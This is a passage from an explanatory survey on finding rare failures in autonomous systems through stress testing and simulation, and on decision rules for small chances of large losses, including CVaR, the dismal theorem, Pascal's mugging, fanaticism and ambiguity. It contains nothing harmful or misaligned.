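The search program doesn't need information about the system's inner workings. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports an early success with a prototype of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid each other. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision, and the results became part of the evidence for certifying ACAS X.

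*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the search in adaptive stress testing tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided, and to find the same types repeatedly. Building knowledge of driving into the search produced a wider range of crashes. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) reports that looking for failures in a crude, fast simulator first greatly reduced the number of steps needed in a detailed one.

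Most of this work used simple driving software from research laboratories. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In the test, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The researchers compared a diffusion model, a kind of generator best known for making images, with plain simulation and adaptive stress testing. They repeatedly retrained the diffusion model on the most dangerous 30% of the error patterns it generated.

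| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 2,000 | 0% | No collisions |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

None of these percentages estimates how often the truck would crash on a road, because the last two methods chose the errors to cause collisions. Adaptive stress testing found collisions most efficiently, but nearly all of them followed one pattern. The diffusion model's collisions were more varied and involved much likelier errors. Of its nine collisions, four were physically unavoidable by the end and five were the planner's fault. The study covered only one type of manoeuvre and one type of sensor error, so it doesn't show how many other faults the planner has.

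### Driving tests in hostile traffic

Teaching a program to cause realistic crashes is a rare-event problem, because most moments of driving contain no information about how to cause one. If 1 training example in a million is informative, a batch of 1,000 will contain none 99.9% of the time. Liu and Feng proved that, under simplifying assumptions, training on everything then makes the variance of the training signal at least a million times larger than training on only the informative examples. This result is the core of their "curse of rarity" argument. A safer car also produces fewer informative examples, so further improvement becomes harder as the car improves.

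Feng, Sun and colleagues had already used this idea to speed up driving tests in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They built simulated traffic from records of ordinary driving. Most vehicles behaved normally throughout, but at dangerous moments a neural network set the probability that one of them would make a hostile move, such as cutting in. The researchers trained the network only on these moments, skipping more than 99% of the time steps. They then weighted each crash according to how much more likely the hostile moves had made it.

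In a simulated test on 400 metres of two-lane highway, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary traffic. Estimating its ordinary crash rate to within 30% took an average of 91,000 tests instead of 190 million, a speed-up of about 2,100. The speed-up would have been close to 20,000 with equal weights, so the uneven weights reduced it about tenfold. The researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer supplied virtual traffic. The crash-rate estimates from these drives took 156 and 117 tests, compared with more than 20 million each in ordinary simulated traffic.

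The speed-up is a major advance over counting crashes on the road, but the result depends on the traffic model. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased because they agree on average with estimates from ordinary simulated traffic. If real drivers do something that the simulated ones never do, both sets of estimates will be wrong. The tests also varied only the road layout and the movement of vehicles, leaving out factors such as weather and road signs. Another method of training the network made the car crash increasingly often during training but led to an estimated crash rate that was too low, so a growing number of failures does not show that a test covers all possible failures.

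### Scenes made on request

Newer simulators generate the surroundings as well as the traffic. Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos, to produce matching camera images and readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Engineers can change the car's actions, rearrange the road and other road users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a lorry facing the wrong way and blocking the road, and snow on a street lined with palm trees.

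Waymo argues that simulators trained only on a fleet's own recordings learn from limited experience, whereas Genie 3 can generate things its cars have never encountered. This is a good reason to expect more varied tests, but the company didn't measure how much safer they make its cars. Engineers can use a scene made on request to see what the car would do near an elephant, for example, but the scene's probability is unknown, so they can't weight the result to estimate how often the car will crash.

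### Training on rare cases

Developers can give rare examples, real or simulated, more influence in training. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) penalizes errors on rare failures more heavily and searches for more examples near the point where a robot can no longer stop safely. *Real-DRL* (2025) increases the share of unusual cases in each training batch as the machine gets closer to its safety limits.

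Such rebalancing has limits. According to Liu and Feng, existing methods usually handle imbalances below 1,000 to 1, while the imbalance in driving data often exceeds a million to one. A large network can also memorise a few rare examples, after which giving those examples more weight makes little difference.

Distributionally robust training aims to do well on the worst of several distributions instead of on the average. In the simplest version, developers divide the examples into groups and choose the model *f* that minimises the largest group loss:

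min over *f* of max over *g* of R_g(*f*)

R_g is the average loss on group *g*. In 2019 Sagawa, Koh and colleagues tested this on pictures of land birds and water birds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training examples showed water birds on a land background. Ordinary training gave 97.3% accuracy overall but 60.0% on the worst group. The robust method, with a strong penalty on large weights in the network, gave 96.6% overall and 84.6% on the worst group. When the task was classifying hair colour in photographs of faces, overall accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.5%, while the worst group's rose from 41.1% to 86.7%. Without the stronger penalty, the robust method did not improve accuracy on the worst group of faces, because the network had already fitted nearly all its training examples.

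Gains of that size are worth a drop of about one percentage point if errors on the rare group are serious. But the method protects only the groups that developers have listed. Versions without a list focus on the examples with the highest loss, some of which are mislabelled.

Developers can also collect a model's own failures. *RefineDrive* (2026) runs a trained driving model through simulated scenarios, picks out the collisions it caused and the times it left the road, and retrains it on corrected versions. *FIRE-VLA* (2026) shows that learning from failures can lower the average error solely by preventing a few enormous errors. Its model's planned paths had an average error 0.35 metres smaller than those of a model trained with a rival method, but the rival model had smaller errors at the median and even at the 95th percentile. When the researchers counted every error above 20 metres as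 exactly 20, the rival model's average error was 2 centimetres smaller.

Near misses provide more examples than crashes because they occur about a thousand times as often in simulated tests, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026). Training on both near misses and crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% at the university's test track, though the announcement gives no separate result for ordinary driving. Henry Liu, who directs the track, describes a "seesaw problem" in which training a car to handle one fault brings out another. Waymo's school-bus fault was a similar case, so developers need to repeat the old tests after each repair.

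Another method is to vary the simulated conditions at random, so that real conditions are more likely to fall within the range the model was trained on. In 2019 OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, varying the cube's size, the friction and other conditions. The hand could still make most moves when researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied two of its fingers together or prodded it with a toy giraffe, none of which was in the simulation. But it performed less well under these disturbances, and even without them it solved the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time. Training for a wide range of conditions can also make a controller more cautious than one tuned to the usual conditions.

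Synthetic examples can also help models recognize rare objects. In 2020 Beery and colleagues added computer-generated deer to photographs from wildlife cameras, and a classifier made considerably fewer errors on real deer, which were rare in its training data. Varied poses and lighting helped most. Sun and colleagues similarly propose training weather models on simulated storms.

### What simulators leave out

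The main objection to all these methods is that a simulator contains only what its makers or its data put into it. *Closing Sim2Real Gaps* gives a small example, in which a self-driving car accelerated and steered too abruptly, but the developers missed this in the simulator and found it only when they drove the real car. A missing physical process, like the one in the Castle Bravo model, is worse because no search through the simulator's settings can make up for it.

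Defenders reply that many surprises are new combinations of familiar things, which a simulator can produce. Research on software supports this. In 2004 Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. In each, one or two conditions were enough to trigger 70% to 97% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six. To look for failures that need only one or two of ten yes-or-no conditions, engineers can run six well-chosen tests that include every possible pair of settings, instead of trying all 1,024 combinations.

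Simulators based on physics can also produce events more extreme than any on record. In 2017 Thompson and colleagues at Britain's Met Office used a climate model to simulate many more winters than had been observed. They estimated a 7% chance each winter that at least one month would break the rainfall record for south-east England. The model could produce such months because the same physics governs ordinary and record rain. There is less reason to trust a simulator trained only on past recordings to produce unprecedented events realistically, as AI weather models' poor forecasts of some extremes suggest.

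Waymo's recalls only partly support the reply. They all involved familiar things that a simulator could have contained, but somebody still has to choose the right combination. Waymo's examples from February 2026 included a residential cul-de-sac under floodwater. Two months later, one of its cars detected water on a 40 mph road in San Antonio, slowed down and drove in. That fault affected only faster roads, so a test in a cul-de-sac would not have exposed it.

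The test must also count the right things as failures. The cars that passed stopped school buses didn't hit anyone, so a search that rewarded only collisions would have missed them. Engineers can add traffic laws to the search, but they may forget some, and it is hard to write a precise rule for how a car should respond to a police officer's gestures.

Developers can find some of a simulator's errors by replacing a simulated part with a real one. *Closing Sim2Real Gaps* describes driving a real car among virtual road users, much as Feng and colleagues did. In the first round, the car spent 6.7 seconds dangerously close to a collision. The developers corrected the simulated car and adjusted the controls, and by the tenth round that time was zero. Such a test can reveal a wrong assumption about the brakes without endangering anyone, but the virtual pedestrians' behavior is still limited by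 their programming or data.

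## How should a planner weigh a small chance of a very large loss?

Engineers are often unsure how likely a failure is, but even when they know, it is hard to decide whether to accept the risk. For example, plan A might cost $1 million for certain, while plan B has a 0.001 probability of costing $500 million and otherwise costs nothing.

### Expected utility

The prevailing theory of rational choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), is that people should maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The planner multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

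EU(plan) = Σ *p*(outcome) × *u*(outcome)

If each unit of loss lowers utility by the same amount, B is the better plan because its expected loss is 0.5 and A's is 1.

But losing 500 may be more than 500 times as bad as losing 1. Economists often use the logarithm of wealth as utility, which makes every halving of wealth equally bad. On that assumption, a company worth 1,000 should still choose B. A company worth 600 should choose A, because B could leave it with only 100.

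### Averaging the worst cases

Planners can also look at the bad cases directly. Banks have long used value at risk, the loss that a plan does not exceed in a chosen share of cases, such as 99%. Plan B loses nothing in 99.9% of cases, so its value at risk is 0, compared with 1 for plan A. Plan B's possible loss of 500 does not affect this figure.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. In 1,000 typical runs of plan B, the ten worst are one disaster and nine runs that cost nothing, so their average cost is 50. Plan A costs 1 in every run and is therefore much better by this measure. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that the CVaR of a cost *C* over the worst fraction *q* of cases is the lowest value of the following expression for any threshold *t*:

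*t* + E[max(*C* − *t*, 0)] / *q*

For plan B the best threshold is 0, which gives 0.5/0.01, or 50 again.

*Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) equivalently defines CVaR as the highest expected cost an adversary could produce by changing the probabilities within a limit. For the worst 1% of outcomes, the adversary may multiply any probability by up to 100. Raising the disaster's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 gives an expected cost of 50. Minimising CVaR therefore also protects somewhat against underestimating a probability.

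CVaR can make planners too cautious if they apply it to each risk separately. By this standard, a planner should pay up to 50 to avoid plan B's expected loss of 0.5. A company with 1,000 such independent risks would then pay up to 50,000 to avoid, on average, one disaster that costs 500. If the company instead applies CVaR to its total loss, it should pay at most about 2.2 per risk, because the worst 1% of outcomes contain about 4.4 disasters on average, for a total loss of about 2,200.

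### Limiting the probability of failure

A chance constraint is an upper limit on the probability of failure. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest expected cost among those that satisfy

P(failure) ≤ δ

If losing 500 counts as failure and δ is 1 in 100, plan B is acceptable, and the planner will choose it because its average loss is lower. Lowering δ to 1 in 10,000 rules it out. Once a loss counts as failure, its size makes no difference, so a loss of 500 million instead of 500 would not change whether plan B is acceptable.

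| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 1 | 0.5 | B |
| Lowest 99% value at risk | 1 | 0 | B |
| Lowest CVaR, worst 1% | 1 | 50 | A |
| Failure at most 1 in 100 | Allowed | Allowed | B |
| Failure at most 1 in 10,000 | Allowed | Ruled out | A |

A limit on the probability of a large loss should cover the whole plan instead of each step. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) limits the probability that a robot collides with something anywhere on its path. If a robot takes 1,000 steps, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, it will hit something 63% of the time. To keep the chance of a collision on the whole path to 1%, the chance at each step must be only about 1 in 100,000.

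### How a planning program can overlook a disaster

Most real plans have many steps, and each choice depends on what has happened so far. Computer scientists usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes, which list the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities and losses that follow. *DESPOT* (2016) explains that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 5 actions and 10 possible observations at each step, there are over 300 million possible histories after 5 steps.

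Many planning programs simulate only a sample of possible futures. *Influence-Augmented Online Planning for Complex Environments* (2020) describes one such program, POMCP, which runs many simulations, concentrates on the most promising branches, and takes the action with the best average result. Some sampling planners also replace the true probabilities of observations with their frequencies in the sample, according to *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014). An event that never comes up in the simulations then does not affect the decision.

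Suppose the disaster in plan B costs 5,000 instead of 500. Plan B's expected cost is then 5, so plan A is clearly better on average. If the program simulates plan B 500 times, there is a 61% chance that no disaster occurs and the estimated cost is zero. If exactly one disaster occurs, the estimate is 10, twice the true figure. Using CVaR or a chance constraint would not help, because in a sample without disasters, the worst 1% of outcomes also have zero cost and the failure rate is zero.

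A robot that has to act within a second may not have time to run enough plain simulations to see a rare disaster. Importance sampling would reduce the number it needs. *ARES* (2016) adapts a related method to search for plans. That method approaches a rare event through a series of more likely stages.

Minimising CVaR is harder over many steps because the adversary in the second definition has one limit for the whole run. If it multiplies the probability of an early event by 20, it can multiply later ones by only 5. The right amount of caution therefore depends on what has already happened as well as on the current state, so the program has to keep track of both.

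### Ruin

Some losses leave no chance to recover. A company with a 1% chance each year of such a loss has about a 61% chance of lasting 50 years (0.99⁵⁰) and a 13% chance of lasting 200. For a 99% chance of lasting 50 years, it would have to reduce the yearly risk to about 1 in 5,000.

An average over many cases can hide the risk of ruin in each one. If 1,000 investors each earn 10% in a good year but have a 1% chance every year of losing everything for good, then after 50 years about 605 of them will have 117 times their original money and 395 will have nothing. The average is 71 times the original money, compared with 11 times from a safe 5% a year. Investors who had agreed to share their gains and losses could each receive roughly that average, but an investor alone has a 39% chance of ending up with nothing. Over 500 years the average becomes enormous, while each investor's chance of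 having any money left falls below 1%.

Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that over a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to always choose the option with the highest expected value. With the original plans A and B, for example, always choosing A over 10,000 independent choices costs 10,000, while always choosing B costs about 5,000 on average and has a more than 99% chance of costing less than A. But if a single loss of 500 would bankrupt the planner, the chance of completing the series with B is only about 1 in 22,000.

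A planner using expected utility can account for ruin by counting everything that ruin would prevent. Going bankrupt in the first year costs a company that would otherwise have operated for 50 years the profits of the other 49, as well as the immediate loss.

### The dismal theorem

An expected loss is useful only if it is finite, and with a heavy enough tail it may not be. The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this problem can arise whenever people estimate an unlimited risk from limited data. The argument concerns how much consumption society should give up now for one certain extra unit in the future:

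1. An extra unit is worth more to poor people than to rich ones. Under a common assumption, its value is proportional to 1/*C*^η, where *C* is consumption. If η is 2, halving consumption makes the extra unit worth four times as much.
2. Economists often assume that the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve with a known spread. The average value of the extra unit is then finite.
3. In reality they have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Allowing for all the spreads that fit the data turns the bell curve into a distribution with a power-law tail.
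4. As the fall in the logarithm of consumption gets larger, its probability shrinks like a power while the value of the extra unit grows exponentially. The product eventually grows without limit, so the average is infinite.

More data makes the tail thinner but does not remove the problem. If the tail's density falls in proportion to the inverse tenth power of the drop, and η is 2, the product of the density and the value rises from about 0.002 for a drop of 5 to 0.05 for a drop of 10 and 23,000 for a drop of 20.

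A drop of 20 would leave each person with about two billionths of today's consumption, which nobody could survive. Weitzman therefore set a minimum level of consumption and linked it to how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. With η at 2, the minimum is 1% of present consumption at one plausible payment rate and 0.1% at a rate ten times as high. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is that, for any fixed amount of data, the amount worth giving up for the extra unit grows without limit as this payment rate rises. The result of a cost-benefit analysis can therefore depend mainly on the payment rate, which nobody knows.

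Weitzman applied the idea to climate change, assuming a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the Earth by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" but argued that their vagueness was a reason to take the possibility of extreme warming more seriously.

William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions (Nordhaus (2009), *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*). A later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus (2010)), objects to the assumption that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. That assumption implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance that it will hit the Earth. Nordhaus also noted that a huge expected loss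 does not by itself justify any policy. If nothing can stop the worst asteroids, the damage they might do should not affect the choice of defences.

A heavy tail alone also doesn't make the average value of the extra unit infinite. If the probability that consumption falls below a level *c* is proportional to *c*^*a*, the average is finite as long as η is less than *a*. Nordhaus estimated *a* from economic disasters in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and got about 4.2 for the whole sample, but only 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. He says that with an exponent of 3, the theorem applies only if η is at least 4. He appears to have set this threshold one too high by treating the exponent for the probability as the exponent for the density. For the largest declines, the threshold would then be 2.4, which is only slightly above Weitzman's η of 2, and the estimate has a standard error of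 0.75. National disasters since 1950 are also weak evidence about a collapse of the whole world economy.

Nordhaus's practical test is to include rarer and rarer events and see whether the best decision stops changing much. Suppose a building code that considers once-in-a-century earthquakes keeps houses 100 metres from a fault. If including rarer earthquakes raises the distance to 110 metres and then hardly changes it, the planner can stop adding them. If the distance keeps rising, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the rarest events dominate the decision and there may be no best policy.

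In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman replied that his main idea does not depend on the particular mathematics. Nordhaus's own climate models used the same kind of utility function, so Weitzman argued that if the function's extreme results discredit it, those models are unreliable too. He also objected that such models estimate the damage from extreme warming by extending a curve chosen for small temperature changes.

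Later work supports a weaker version of Weitzman's conclusion. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021) reviews a model in which society should pay 10% of its consumption every year to prevent all warming if consumption could fall to 0.5% of its present level, and 99% if it could fall to a ten-millionth. Another model, which limits how far temperature can rise, gives only 3–5%. The paper cites an estimate that running the world economy without carbon emissions would cost 7.4% of its output. Eliminating emissions could therefore be justified even if the possible loss is limited, but the answer depends on where the limit is. Learning also helps, because governments can change course if they find that the climate is more sensitive than they expected.

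### Pascal's mugging

In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a puzzle called "Pascal's Mugging". An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to reward him the next day. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a 1 in a quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep the promise. If the mugger offers a reward worth 10 quadrillion wallets, handing over the wallet has an expected value of 10 wallets. The same kind of calculation applies if the mugger threatens enormous harm instead.

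Pascal could answer that larger promises are less believable. This reply works only if the probability that the mugger will keep his promise falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows, which is hard to show in every case.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a donor who can spend $2,000 on bednets, which will certainly save one life, or on research with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. The research has the higher expected value, and this would be true even if the bednets saved a billion lives. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if, for any certain good, it ranks a tiny chance of a large enough prize higher. The definition in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) also covers losses, so that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse.

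### Why fanaticism is hard to avoid

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 trades the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and has less than 1 chance in 10²¹ of working, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

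Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has one of three unattractive implications. If the theory is reckless (their word for fanatical), a planner should make all the trades. If it is timid, then at some point no increase in the prize justifies even a tiny extra risk. Otherwise, X can be better than Y and Y better than Z without X being better than Z.

The same argument works for losses. A person who has a less than 1 in 10²¹ chance of suffering for an unimaginably long time could make a trade that cuts the length of the suffering by 90% but makes it about 0.1% likelier. After 50,000 such trades, the person would be certain to suffer for one year.

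Timidity usually comes from a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. If no loss can be worse than 1 million units, removing a 1 in a trillion chance of disaster is never worth more than a millionth of a unit. Weitzman's minimum level of consumption is a limit of this kind. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that such limits are right for suffering, because an extra year of suffering does not seem to matter less when there has already been a lot.

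A limit can also make distant events relevant to present choices. Suppose historians discover that people in ancient Egypt suffered far more than anyone had thought. If the badness of all suffering in history has a limit, the total is now closer to it, so preventing suffering today matters less. Wilkinson considers this absurd and uses it as an argument for fanaticism. Russell disputes the argument, and Wilkinson defends it in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

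Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition that fanaticism must be wrong, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than a safe one. That is a good reason to take a 1% risk more seriously, but weak evidence that a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ should determine a choice. Recklessness also has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above any guaranteed finite reward.

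### Ignoring very small probabilities

Bradley Monton proposed in 2019 that people should ignore sufficiently small probabilities, an idea known as Nicolausian discounting. According to Wilkinson, Monton argues that maximising expected value works well over many repetitions, but each person lives only once and makes too few choices to expect a very unlikely gain. Wilkinson replies that so many people make moral decisions that the gains will eventually come. That reply works for a chance of 1 in a million. But if 10 billion people each took a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance every second for the age of the universe, the probability of even one success would be about 1 in 10⁷². For chances that small, Wilkinson's reply depends on the further suggestion that the universe contains infinitely many decision-makers.

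Any fixed threshold for ignoring small probabilities has awkward results. With a threshold of 1 in a million, a planner would pay nothing to remove a risk of losing a trillion dollars if its probability were just below the threshold, but about a million dollars if it were just above. The threshold is also hard to choose. In the 18th century the naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, which would mean ignoring a fault that costs $10 million once in 100,000 uses. One defence of ignoring small probabilities is that nobody can be perfectly precise, so people may treat a probability close to zero as zero. Wilkinson answers that the threshold would need the same leeway, so people could also ignore probabilities slightly above it, and repeating this step would eventually allow them to ignore everything.

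Ignoring small risks also makes a decision depend on how the risks are described. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, makes this objection and adds that people would become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one. Suppose a factory has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding, and an engineer divides it among 20 equally likely causes. Each cause then has a probability of 1 in 2 million, so a manager who ignores risks below 1 in a million would ignore them all. Risks can also add up across decisions. Someone who takes a million independent risks, each just below that threshold, has about a 63% chance that at least one ends badly.

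Grouping outcomes can solve part of the problem. In tail discounting, the planner ranks outcomes from best to worst and ignores only those at the extreme ends, up to a fixed total probability. The 20 causes then count together, because they lead to the same explosion. But Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise procedure of this sort, including tail discounting, leads to either fanatical choices or circular preferences.

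Circular preferences may leave a person open to exploitation. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, considers somebody who prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Starting with Z, this person would pay a penny to swap it for Y, another to swap Y for X, and a third to swap X for Z, ending up with Z again and three pence poorer. The person could avoid the loss by foreseeing the later trades and refusing the first, which weakens the argument. A mugger can also exploit a fanatic by repeatedly coming back with larger promises.

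Christian Tarsney proposes a middle position called permissivism, according to a summary of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. It allows a person's preferences to be incomplete, so they need not rank either a certain good or a tiny chance of an enormous one above the other. Pascal could then rationally refuse to give the mugger his wallet without ignoring any probability or putting a limit on value, but it would also be rational to hand it over.

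## How can one plan when the probabilities, or the possibilities, are unknown?

The rules for weighing a small chance of a large loss require a probability. Planners often have only a wide range of plausible probabilities, and sometimes their list of possible events omits the one that matters.

### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg asked people to imagine two urns, each holding 100 balls. One has 50 red and 50 black, and the other has red and black in an unknown proportion. A player wins $100 by drawing the colour they bet on. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but whichever colour they bet on, they would rather draw from the 50–50 urn.

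No probabilities fit these choices. Preferring the 50–50 urn when betting on red implies that red has a probability below 50% in the other urn. Preferring it when betting on black implies the same for black, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

Ellsberg's second example has a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People usually prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but they also usually prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Adding yellow improves both bets equally, so by the sure-thing principle it should not reverse the preference. The statistician L. J. Savage had used this principle as one of the axioms in his proof that a rational person acts as if every event had a probability.

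Ellsberg attributed the choices to ambiguity, which depends on how much information people have, how reliable it is and whether it is consistent. Many people, including Savage, kept their choices after learning that those choices broke the axioms. Frank Knight made a similar comparison in 1921 and assumed that someone who did not know the mix of colours would have to treat them as equally likely.

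Ellsberg collected these answers informally, and later evidence is mixed. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the point at which people were indifferent between a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds. Ambiguity aversion played only a secondary role, and Knight's assumption predicted the choices better than rival rules did. But a planner can have good reasons for caution even if most people in a laboratory show little ambiguity aversion. Paté-Cornell notes that the usual theory combines chance and lack of knowledge into one probability and allows only for risk aversion, although a decision-maker may also want to avoid ambiguity.

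### Worst cases and regrets

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proposed a rule that accounts for Ellsberg's choices. The planner keeps a set *C* of probability distributions instead of a single one, and values each plan by its lowest expected utility across the set:

V(plan) = min over P in *C* of E_P[ *u*(plan) ]

In the urn with three colours, the probability of drawing red is 1/3, and the probability of drawing black is between 0 and 2/3. If each bet is valued by its expected payoff in the worst case, a bet that pays $100 on red is worth about $33, and the same bet on black is worth nothing because there may be no black balls. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth about $67 whatever the mix of the two colours, but a bet on "red or yellow" is worth only about $33 because there may be no yellow balls.

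Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if they follow this rule. Under the most distinctive axiom, uncertainty aversion, someone who is indifferent between betting on red and on black in the unknown urn should be at least as happy to let a fair coin choose the colour, since that gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The theorem does not determine which distributions belong in the set. With a single distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If every distribution is allowed, it becomes the statistician Abraham Wald's older maximin rule, which considers only the worst outcome.

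Savage proposed minimising regret instead. The regret of a plan in a given situation is its cost minus the cost of the plan that would have been best there, and minimax regret selects the plan with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose a town is considering a flood barrier, with these total costs:

| Plan | Mild floods | Severe floods | Highest cost | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 0 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
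| Medium barrier | 20 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| High barrier | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The worst-case rule leads to the high barrier, and minimax regret leads to the medium one. If *p* is the probability of severe floods, the expected cost is 100*p* with no barrier, 20 + 30*p* with the medium barrier and 40 with the high barrier. Expected cost is therefore lowest with no barrier when *p* is below about 29%, with the medium barrier when *p* is between 29% and 67%, and with the high barrier above that.

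If officials believe only that *p*, the probability of a severe flood, lies between 10% and 40%, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule gives worst-case expected costs of 40, 32 and 40, so they should build the medium barrier. The rule uses only the top of the range because severe floods never cost less than mild ones here. An official who insists that *p* might be 70% can therefore change the decision to the high barrier, so officials would still have to argue about the upper limit.

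The pure worst-case rule ignores likelihood, so it would choose the high barrier even if the probability of severe floods were one in a billion. Minimax regret has a different weakness, because adding an option can change the decision even if nobody chooses it. Suppose the town could also move the district uphill, which would cost 70 with mild floods but only 5 with severe ones, because the national government would refund most of the expense in that case. The highest regrets become 95 for no barrier, 45 for the medium one, 40 for the high one and 70 for moving. The town now builds the high barrier, although neither barrier has changed.

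### Plans that work in many futures

Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" when experts do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities or on how the system works. A handbook, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, presents five approaches to it. One is robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed at the RAND Corporation. It starts with a plan instead of a forecast:

1. Analysts simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
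2. They pick out the futures in which the plan fails and look for conditions that these have in common.
3. They change the plan to cope better with those conditions and test it again.
4. Officials judge whether the remaining conditions for failure are likely enough to justify paying for more protection.

Probabilities are used only at the last step, where a rough judgement may be enough. The town choosing a flood barrier can build the medium one if everyone agrees that the probability of severe floods is above 29% and below 67%, even if they disagree about the exact number.

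When Lempert and Groves applied the method to a water agency in Southern California, they found that the agency's plan failed mostly when rainfall declined, climate change reduced water imports, and less water soaked into the ground, all at the same time. The agency learned from this what to monitor. But the analysis can only find failures that the computer model can produce.

Adaptive plans leave part of the decision until later. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, which uses the Rhine Delta in the Netherlands as its example, planners work out when each measure would stop meeting its goals and which measures could then follow it. They also choose signposts, such as the sea level, and start the next measure when a signpost reaches a trigger value.

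The trigger has to leave enough time to act. Suppose a barrier can cope with 50 centimetres of sea-level rise, and raising it takes ten years. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, work has to begin at 40 centimetres. If the rate could double, work has to begin at 30, which means spending the money earlier and perhaps unnecessarily. Triggers suit gradual changes like this one, but a freak storm can arrive before any indicator has changed.

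Info-gap decision theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, measures how wrong a best estimate can be before a plan fails. If *û* is the estimate of an unknown quantity *u*, and *c* is the highest acceptable cost, then in the simplest case

robustness(plan) = the largest α for which cost(plan, *u*) ≤ *c* whenever |*u* − *û*| ≤ α

If engineers expect a flood of 3 metres and a wall holds back floods of up to 5 metres, the wall's robustness is 2 metres. The planner prefers the plan with the larger robustness and doesn't need probabilities to choose it.

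The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap decision theory for years. In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* (2010), he argued that its measure of robustness is a simple case of Wald's maximin and equivalent to the radius of stability, an established measure that he dates to about 1960 in *Risk Analysis 101*. His more serious objection, in *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012), is that the method examines only the neighbourhood of the estimate, although its advocates recommend it for cases where the estimate is poor and the range of possibilities is vast.

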